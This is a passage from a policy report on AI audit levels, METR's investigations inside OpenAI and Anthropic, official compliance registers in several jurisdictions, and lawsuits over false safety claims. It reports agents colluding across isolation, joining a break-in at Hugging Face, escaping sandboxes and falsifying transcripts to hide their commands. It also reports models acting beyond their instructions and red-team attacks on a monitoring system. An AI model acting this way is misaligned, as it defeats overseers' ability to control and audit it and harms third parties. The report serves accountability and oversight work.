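| AAL-1 | Limited time with particular systems and some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Limited | Frontier AI generally, as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | Broader access to internal records and staff, covering the organization as well as its models | Moderate | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Deeper and longer access, with much less reliance on the company's word | High | A later goal, once the methods are ready |
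| AAL-4 | Continuous access, with ways to detect records that the company has hidden or altered | Very high, even against a deceptive company | A later goal, once the methods are ready |

With such a scale, a developer could no longer use the word "audited" for both a two-week review of one chatbot and a year-long audit inside the company. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look beyond products on sale and consider how a developer uses models internally, protects its information and makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm before its release.

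The upper levels are partly aspirational, because auditors do not yet have all the technical tools for them. Without high quality standards, according to the proposal, audits could become a box-ticking exercise. Deep access also creates a security risk for developers, since every outsider with confidential files is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, although it believed that they had reached no sensitive information.

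An outsider with fairly narrow access can sometimes learn a lot by trying to break a system. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. A successful attack is strong evidence of a weakness, but an attack may fail only because the attacker was unlucky or ran out of time.

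### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows what outside investigators can establish when the company they are investigating sets many of the terms. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

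METR took no payment, as is its standard policy, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that the inquiry therefore used a model from the same family as the models that took part in the attack.

The credits look like the lesser problem. They were worth about half of one percent of the roughly $71 million in funding commitments METR had raised in the preceding six months, and METR used them on the investigation itself. Losing them would have slowed the work, but METR did not need them to survive.

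METR does need companies to keep letting it in. It says in a footnote that its work relies on strong relationships with AI companies and that it knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It writes that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. Few auditors are so frank about this pressure, which a central fund like Gujarat's would not have removed. A plant in Gujarat could not refuse to let its auditor in, whereas OpenAI could have declined to invite METR.

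OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry. It chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and left out earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check the report's claims. A reader can therefore cite METR for what the agents did in that period, but not as evidence that OpenAI has since fixed the problem or that it complied with SB 53, since METR examined neither.

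Within those dates, the investigators depended on records that OpenAI collected for them. The original plan was for two days on site. When METR questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and later objected that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more. METR says these broader datasets greatly strengthened the report. The team ended up with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. These were so numerous and long that METR had to use AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", for much of the analysis.

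The agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found this kind of tampering, all of it small in scale, in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Like financial auditors, AI auditors have to worry about clients who falsify records, but they may also have to worry about models that do so without the client's knowledge.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. For example, it limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets, so METR paraphrased others. But METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. That statement at least helps readers distinguish a report missing some details from one missing its central evidence.

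### METR's team inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR on October 15, 2026. Six METR employees now have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic also said in the announcement that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

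METR may publish what it finds, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. However, Anthropic can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what belongs in them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Dmytro Sizov's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about how Anthropic builds its models among the categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

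Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its terms were less generous, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whatever the category. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry, especially for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment because they can't follow most of the reasoning behind its conclusions.

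Even so, readers learned things that they would not have learned from Anthropic. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In a private version, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although it thought its central estimate, just under two, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with that figure but gave readers a false sense of distance from the threshold.

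METR disagreed with the company on a related point in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, before it had desks at Anthropic, METR (2026) had also found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR also published an updated review, based on changes it expected Anthropic to make.

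Preparing for an outside examination can reveal problems. Under a separate agreement, METR is investigating the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, including the one involving Mythos 5. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set that its own search had missed.

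In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before the team's placement was announced, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges contends that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

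METR's published criticism is evidence that it does not simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. The criticism does not rule out subtler effects, such as an evaluator leaving a question unasked or softening a sentence to keep a relationship healthy. METR has acknowledged that its work at OpenAI involved pressure to soften its wording. METR's team at Anthropic may have close to the access that Brundage and colleagues envisage for AAL-2, but METR has much more access than independence.

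Gyges's strongest point is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners have legal powers, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot make them leave. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding would help, but METR already declines payment from the companies it assesses, so a legal right to stay inside them would change its position more.

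## Which official records of AI compliance exist, and who has checked them?

Most official records of AI compliance show only that a company has filed a document or made a promise. Officials in California, New York and the EU rarely check the contents first, and California keeps some of what it receives secret. The main exceptions are Illinois's audits, which don't start until 2028, and China's list of approved AI services, where officials mainly test for forbidden content. In September 2026 California also passed two laws about the people who check AI systems. These laws will give the public some information about auditors but very little about developers.

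### California's frameworks and incident reports

California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks since January 2026. Each company posts its framework on its own website. The law does not require any official to approve the frameworks, collect them in one place or list the companies that must have one.

To check whether every large developer has published a framework, an outsider must first work out which companies the law covers. That depends partly on how much computing power a company used in training, which many companies don't disclose. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders could tell which companies they cover.

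Reports of serious incidents go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Developers and members of the public file them confidentially through the same online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The form can be very short, but it must give the date, a plain description, why the event qualifies as a serious incident, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Officials must review the developers' reports and may review the public's.

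The public will see only a summary. From January 2027, Cal OES must send the governor and the Legislature a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. CalMatters, a nonprofit news outlet, points out that readers will not learn which models were involved.

These summaries may include few incidents, because SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even if the first summary contains no incidents, AI agents may have broken into other companies' systems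 during the year.

The deadline also favors companies that notice problems late, because developers have 15 days from when they discover an incident, however long ago it happened. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic did not detect it until late September. The false tip almost certainly fell below California's reporting threshold, but even for an incident above it, those two months would not have counted toward the 15 days.

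### The federal reporting "mandate" of October 2026

Federal officials asked for much broader reporting in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. On October 9, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models".

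The task force's full statement, reproduced in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), is much weaker than a regulation, although news coverage called this a mandate and the task force itself said that the process was "not optional". The statement refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, but it cites no statute, sets no penalty and does not define an incident. The task force also has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). A company that stayed silent might anger the government, which could matter a great deal to a federal contractor, but the statement alone gives no one the power to fine the company.

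A few days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. Three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, then published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It lists ten practices, including notifying the government and sharing information publicly, and describes all of them as voluntary.

The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and thereby compromises the limits its operator had set. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. Hoefer argues that the visa applications look a lot like such an incident, since the model was supposed to fill out a practice form and moved to the real one when the practice form failed to load. The guidance also covers near-misses, which SB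 53 leaves out.

California imposes a legal duty only for a narrowly defined set of incidents, and the broader federal definition carries no legal duty. What the public learns about incidents like the visa applications therefore still depends largely on what companies choose to publish. Companies have some reason to hold back, because a candid report about what failed and when engineers knew would help other developers but could also help someone suing the company.

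California could give federal guidance legal force. SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then declare that it will follow the federal document, and failing to do so would violate California law. The federal document would not have to require reports to California, so incidents that companies reported only to the federal government might be missing from the state's yearly summary, which covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed.

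### New York's register and Illinois's audits

Once New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, the state's Department of Financial Services will publish the names of the companies that have filed a disclosure statement. This register will be the closest thing in the United States to an official list of frontier developers.

The statement contains no information about safety testing, so a developer that tests its models for months could appear next to one that barely tests them, with nothing to distinguish the two.

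The register could still be useful because it shows the public which companies accept that the law applies to them, so journalists and researchers know whose frameworks to look for. A missing name is harder to interpret, since the company may be too small to count as a large developer or may have failed to file. New Yorkers may also read too much into an entry because the same department licenses banks and insurers, and those licenses do involve an official review.

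Illinois's yearly audits will produce stronger evidence from 2028, but a favorable report will be a private firm's judgment, not a finding by the state.

The auditor can read unredacted documents and might base an important conclusion on a passage that the public cannot see. The wording of the conclusion will also matter, because an auditor could find that a developer "substantially complied" despite some lapses. A developer that announces "our Illinois audit confirmed our compliance" may have left out the exceptions.

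### The EU's list of signatories

Since August 2025, the European Commission has published a list of companies that have signed the Code of Practice. A company joins by sending in a signed form, and officials do not first test whether it keeps the Code's commitments.

The first version of the signatory list for the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice had about two dozen names, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but also small firms little known outside the industry. The Code's safety chapter applies only to providers of the most capable models, so signing may not commit a small company to anything on severe risks. Meta declined to sign, which is not a breach because the Code is voluntary.

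Under the safety chapter, signatories with the most capable models have to send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each such model, covering its risks and the measures taken against them. The AI Office can therefore learn far more about a signatory than the public can from the list. Under the Code, companies need to publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the list does not show whether officials found a company's documents adequate.

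### The EU's database of high-risk systems

A separate EU database will list AI systems that the AI Act treats as high-risk because of their use, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or decides who can borrow money. These systems may be much simpler than a frontier model, and a general-purpose model does not need an entry merely because it is powerful. If a company builds a hiring tool on GPT-6, the tool would need an entry.

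The provider enters the information itself, and must identify the company and the system, explain the system's purpose and attach a declaration that the system conforms with the law. For most of these systems, the provider also carries out the assessment behind that declaration, so the typical entry is a self-attestation on an official website. Some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may instead need a certificate from an outside body, and the entry then includes the certificate's details.

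A provider may also decide that its system falls into a listed category but poses too little risk to count as high-risk. It must still register the system. A reader could mistake such an entry for evidence that the system meets the high-risk rules, when the provider claims those rules don't apply.

Most of the database will be open to the public, but entries for policing, migration and border control will go into a restricted section, and systems used in critical infrastructure will be registered nationally. The registration duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to December 2, 2027. Until then, a company's absence from the database is not evidence of whether it complies.

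### China's list of approved services

In China, a company appears on the public list only after officials have reviewed its service. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, this step works much more like a license, although the Chinese term for it means "filing".

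A company tests its own model and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Officials there examine the documents and test the model themselves. The national regulator makes the final decision. It had approved 302 services by the end of 2024 and many more since.

The company's own tests follow a detailed standard. The February 2024 version required a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of them had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a sample that it should answer. The last requirement stops a company from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything.

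The published list gives the names of the service and the company, the province and the filing details, but no scores. Readers can tell that a service passed, but not whether it passed easily or what officials asked the company to fix. An approval also reflects the service as it was when officials examined it, and companies keep updating their models.

The larger limit is what the officials test for. The first group of risks in the standard is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes calls to overthrow the political system. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of people's rights. Services from Alibaba and Z.ai are on the list, yet both companies received a D- in the Future of Life Institute's latest index. Both results can be right, because a chatbot can handle politically sensitive questions as Chinese officials want while its developer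 does little about catastrophic risks. China's list has the strongest official check before entry of all the records described here, but it is weak evidence on the risks the American laws cover.

### SB 813: who counts as an expert

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, lets the state designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). The bill changed so much in the Legislature that descriptions of earlier versions are misleading.

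According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a developer was sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Later versions dropped private certification and the presumption, and proposed a state commission on AI standards.

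The enacted text also omits the commission. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces that text beneath a summary that still describes the commission, so someone could easily get this law wrong.

The enacted law requires California's Government Operations Agency to write the application requirements for independent verification organizations (IVOs), the criteria for choosing them and the procedures for suspending them by January 1, 2028. The law sets no date for designating the first IVO, so the state could meet every 2028 deadline without having designated any.

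Applicants will have to show their qualifications and describe their proposed methods. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff and can remain independent of the companies they assess. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from a company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Grounds for suspension include misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

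No developer has to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the announcement from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework "voluntary". If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The law also makes clear that the state is not endorsing any AI system.

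The public would learn little about particular developers even from a successful IVO program. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report must summarize the IVO's methods and describe any relevant changes in its governance or funding, but it does not have to name the companies the IVO assessed or include its findings. The agency must publish its criteria for choosing IVOs. The law does not expressly require it to publish a list of those it has chosen, though it probably would.

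### AB 1405: a register of auditors

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors, also run by the Government Operations Agency. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering.

Under the enacted definition in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI model "that are necessary for compliance with state law". WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes what may be the clearest examples, the child-safety audits that another new law, SB 1119, requires for companion chatbots. SB 53 doesn't require audits, but it does require developers to follow their safety frameworks. If a developer voluntarily hired an outsider to check whether it was following its framework, that audit would probably count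 too.

It is less clear how the law would treat an organization like METR. A general study of how fast AI is speeding up research probably falls outside the definition, but a review of safeguards that a developer promised in its framework might fall inside it. The agency can settle such cases by regulation in the two years before the ban begins.

Auditors supply the information in the register themselves. They must list their contact details, the California laws under which they audit, their certifications and the procedures they follow, with trade secrets removed. They must also explain the basis for any claims about how accurate their methods are. The agency publishes this information along with a registration number, which auditors must show in their advertising.

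The law does not require an exam, an inspection or a review of past audits before an auditor gets a registration number. The number could easily look like a seal of approval in an advertisement, so the agency must state prominently that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the state.

Registered auditors take on duties that the state can enforce. They may not audit their own work or a company whose ties to them would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The enacted law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with an audited company only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can begin job talks as soon as their work on it ends. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

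The audit report would answer many of the questions about a developer that a bare claim of "audited" leaves open. It must give the scope, the results and the evidence for them, and suggest fixes for any deficiencies where appropriate. It must also list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. But the auditor has to give the report only to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

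### What the public will learn about bad auditors

AB 1405 also sets up an online system where anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor. The state must keep these reports while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward. It must share them with other state agencies when enforcement requires it.

The law does not require the state to publish any of these reports. Unlike SB 53, it does not specifically exempt them from public-records requests, so a journalist could ask for them. The state might still refuse under general exemptions, such as those that protect investigations.

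The law does not require the state to publish complaints against auditors or confirmed violations. There are good reasons not to post every complaint, since a rival or a developer unhappy with a critical audit could invent one. If the agency finds that an auditor broke the rules, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The auditor first gets written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

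A removed auditor would presumably no longer appear on the list. A customer could not tell whether the state had removed the firm for misconduct or the firm had stopped working in California. The agency could solve this by publishing its removal decisions, and nothing in the enacted text appears to prevent that.

If the agency determines that a licensed accountant or accounting firm has violated the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

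### The argument over the two laws

The version of SB 813 before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have had a new commission write both a minimum standard for legal compliance and an "advanced" standard for safety. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI. Tech trade associations opposed the bill and AI safety groups supported it, according to the committee's July analysis, *SB 813* (2026).

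Some in the industry worry that nobody yet knows what such standards should contain. The committee quotes Anthropic, which supported outside testing in 2024 but wrote that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". Anthropic wanted industry, government and academics to try out a system before it became compulsory. A premature standard could force companies to spend money on tests that reveal little, and could give customers false confidence in the models that pass.

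McNerney proposed letting independent experts write standards that could "nimbly adapt to evolving technology". The committee added that California had no requirement for independent AI audits, although other states and parts of the industry were moving toward one. By June 2026, Anthropic had changed its position and wanted mandatory testing of the most powerful models by qualified outsiders.

The final bill requires much less of companies than the version the trade associations opposed. The agency must write criteria for choosing verifiers and try to avoid duplicating other audits, but it no longer has to set a safety standard for AI models. The Senate passed an earlier version 31 to 7 and accepted the final one 37 to 0.

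The compromise leaves a large gap in what must be published. In June, Anthropic, one of the companies the Legislature regulates, proposed requiring outside evaluators to publish a review of a developer's latest risk report, including whether they disagreed with its main claims and whether its redactions were justified. Neither California law requires anything similar.

### The strongest status each record can show

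The last column of the table gives the most a reader could conclude from each record if everything in it is accurate. The two California records of auditors and verifiers do not show whether any developer complies. A registered auditor may have found serious breaches at a company, or may never have audited an AI developer.

| Record | What it contains | Official check before entry | Start | Strongest status it can show |
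|---|---|---|---|---|
| California safety frameworks | Each developer's own rules, on its own website | None | January 2026 | Announced |
| California incident reports | Confidential reports, with an anonymized yearly summary | None; officials review developers' reports after filing | January 2026; summaries from 2027 | Filed, with no company named in the summary |
| Federal incident notices | Companies' notices to federal officials | None | Requested in October 2026; process in development | Filed |
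| New York register | Names of large developers that filed a disclosure statement | No review of safety | January 2027 | Officially listed as having filed |
| Illinois audits | An auditor's conclusion on whether the developer "substantially complied" | None; a private auditor examines the evidence | 2028 | Audited |
| EU Code signatories | Names of companies that signed | No review of conduct | August 2025 | Officially listed as having made a promise |
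| EU high-risk database | Providers' descriptions and declarations | Usually none | December 2027 | Self-attested, or certified for some biometric systems |
| China's approved services | Names of services and companies | Yes, including tests by officials | Rules in force since August 2023 | Approved by a regulator, mainly on content |
| California IVOs (SB 813) | Verifiers that the state considers expert | Yes, of the verifier | Rules due by January 2028; no date for designations | Nothing about a developer |
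| California auditor register (AB 1405) | Auditors' own details and procedures | No review of competence required | January 2029 | Nothing about a developer |

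## What happens when a claim of compliance is false?

State attorneys general, customers and investors can all sue a developer over a false safety claim, but each has to prove something different. Most of the cases that have ended involve small companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. Since June 2026, ten states have sued OpenAI, partly over its public statements about safety, and those suits are still at an early stage.

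### What SB 53 forbids

California's SB 53 bans false claims by large developers about following their frameworks. It also bans materially false or misleading statements by any frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The law doesn't define "materially", but courts generally take it to mean that the falsehood would matter to someone relying on the statement.

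The attorney general does not have to show that the developer meant to deceive anyone. The exception for good-faith statements applies only if the statement was also reasonable, so an executive who sincerely believed the company had tested a model but never asked the testing team might not qualify.

California's law sets a penalty only for large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law without facing a fine under it. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million. The law leaves other remedies in place, and the state could still try general consumer law.

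The bans also don't cover many claims about compliance. They probably cover "We comply with SB 53," because the law requires developers to follow their frameworks. But they usually don't cover a false claim to follow the EU's copyright rules, or to have made a chatbot safe for teenagers, because such claims usually have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

### Misleading customers

Consumer law covers a much wider range of statements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is investigating several AI companies, enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) sets out the federal tests. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it.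 If a developer advertises that its AI agents run in isolated environments, it should already have evidence that they do.

A claim matters under this test if it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. A promise on page 20 of a safety framework may be a weak basis for a case because few customers read it, but the same promise in a sales presentation to a hospital or bank could be a strong one.

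A company can be liable for an unfair practice even if it said nothing false. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and then fine the company for violating that order. Many states can seek penalties without first obtaining an order.

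### Misleading investors

Securities law protects investors. A false safety claim counts if a reasonable investor would consider it important, for example because the truth would expose the company to lawsuits or delay a major product. To prove fraud, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) normally has to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. Some other provisions require only negligence.

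The rules are stricter for the registration statement that a company files before selling shares to the public. If the statement contains an important falsehood, even an innocent one, the company can owe money to people who bought the shares, so the good faith that would help a developer under SB 53 would not be enough. Frontier developers now have reason to care about these rules. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic filed an amended registration statement on November 10, 2026, and warned in it that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

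Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking illegal payments from drug makers. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But the Court also held that an opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion, such as that it never consulted a lawyer.

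OpenAI's statement that it is "confident" in its compliance with SB 53 is an opinion like the one in Omnicare. Courts might not apply the Omnicare rule to SB 53, but the reasoning fits because readers will assume that somebody at OpenAI checked.

### Misleading European officials

The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

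This penalty concerns what a company tells officials. An older EU consumer directive applies to statements to the public and bars businesses from falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct. If a business has signed one and advertises this, breaking a firm and checkable commitment in the code can also count as misleading consumers. The AI Act's Code of Practice would probably qualify as such a code, but many of its commitments depend on words such as "appropriate" and may not be firm enough.

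### Penalties for exaggerating AI

Regulators have had the most success against "AI washing", in which a company claims to use AI it doesn't have or exaggerates what its AI can do. The table lists four SEC cases, then one each from the Texas attorney general and the FTC.

| Company | Its claim | What the regulator found or alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It did not have the capabilities it described | $225,000 penalty |
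| Global Predictions, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation, 2025 | Its voice AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | The vast majority of orders needed human help | Order to stop violating the law, with no fine |
| Nate, 2025 | Its AI completed online purchases automatically | Contractors did the work, and the automation rate was effectively zero | SEC suit and criminal charges against the founder, who had raised more than $42 million |
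| Pieces Technologies, 2024 | Its medical AI made severe errors less than once in 100,000 | The figure was probably inaccurate | Five-year settlement with no fine; the company denied wrongdoing |
| DoNotPay, 2025 | Its AI could do the work of a human lawyer | It had never tested whether this was true | $193,000 payment |

Delphia and Global Predictions settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Presto avoided a fine partly because it had cooperated and was in poor financial condition. Its case also concerned who owned the technology, because for a time it did not disclose that all its voice units ran on another company's.

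A frontier developer could easily pay these sums. The facts were also fairly easy to establish once investigators had access, because the question was whether a person or software had entered the order. A claim such as "our safeguards adequately reduce the risk of loss of control" is much harder to disprove, because experts may disagree about how to measure the risk and what level of safeguards is adequate.

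The SEC also had an advantage in the Delphia case because it can routinely inspect the investment advisers it regulates. Delphia admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not used its clients' data as advertised, but it kept making the claim for about two more years. SB 53 gives California's attorney general no comparable inspectors.

The Texas settlement is the closest of the six to a dispute about AI safety. Pieces sold software that summarizes patients' records for hospital staff, and an invented diagnosis in a summary could hurt someone. Under the settlement, if the company advertises an error rate, it must explain what the rate means and how the company calculated it. This is a useful remedy for claims about AI, because hospitals can judge an error rate much better when they know what counts as a "severe" error and who counted the errors.

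### Eight states against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. All eight accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws, but they combine claims about what OpenAI said with claims about what its products did. Florida had brought a similar case in June.

The states say that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failed to adequately disclose known risks. Arkansas alleges that OpenAI sold the chatbot as safe and suitable for teenagers while knowing of serious dangers (Stan, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, 2026). The states also contend that OpenAI gave people the false impression that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*,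 2026).

The states make broader claims about OpenAI's conduct. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They say ChatGPT then encouraged suicide, reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Arkansas also alleges that OpenAI collected children's data without proper age checks. The suits also cite the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests and broke into other companies' systems.

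If a court finds that ChatGPT gave a teenager instructions for self-harm, it still has to compare that with what OpenAI had told the public before it can find deception. "Safe" is vague, and few people would take it to mean that a product never fails. The claim about testing is more promising, because the states could check OpenAI's statements against its internal test records.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said it wanted rules for the whole industry, not for one company. Fortune points out that all the allegations could predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. That may help OpenAI's defence, although later improvements would not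 make an earlier false statement true. The states doubt that the new version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended.

Arkansas is seeking $10,000 for each violation, and another $10,000 for each one that hurt an older or disabled person. It has also asked the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, which is a broad request for a county court case mainly about a chatbot. If the court agreed, a consumer protection case would produce the independent check that SB 53 doesn't require.

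### California against OpenAI

California's suit, filed on November 16, concerns OpenAI's research more than its products. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation after the July break-in at Hugging Face and served a subpoena on September 30. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because "unlawful" practices include breaches of other statutes, this law could offer a way to enforce SB 53.

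The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in "sandboxes", sealed-off computing environments strong enough to hold them. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also says that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

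Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words, which the complaint's introduction mostly paraphrases. A promise of "constant oversight" would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI learning about a two-and-a-half-day attack from the victim. A promise of "robust" monitoring is vaguer, so OpenAI could more easily argue that it had kept it.

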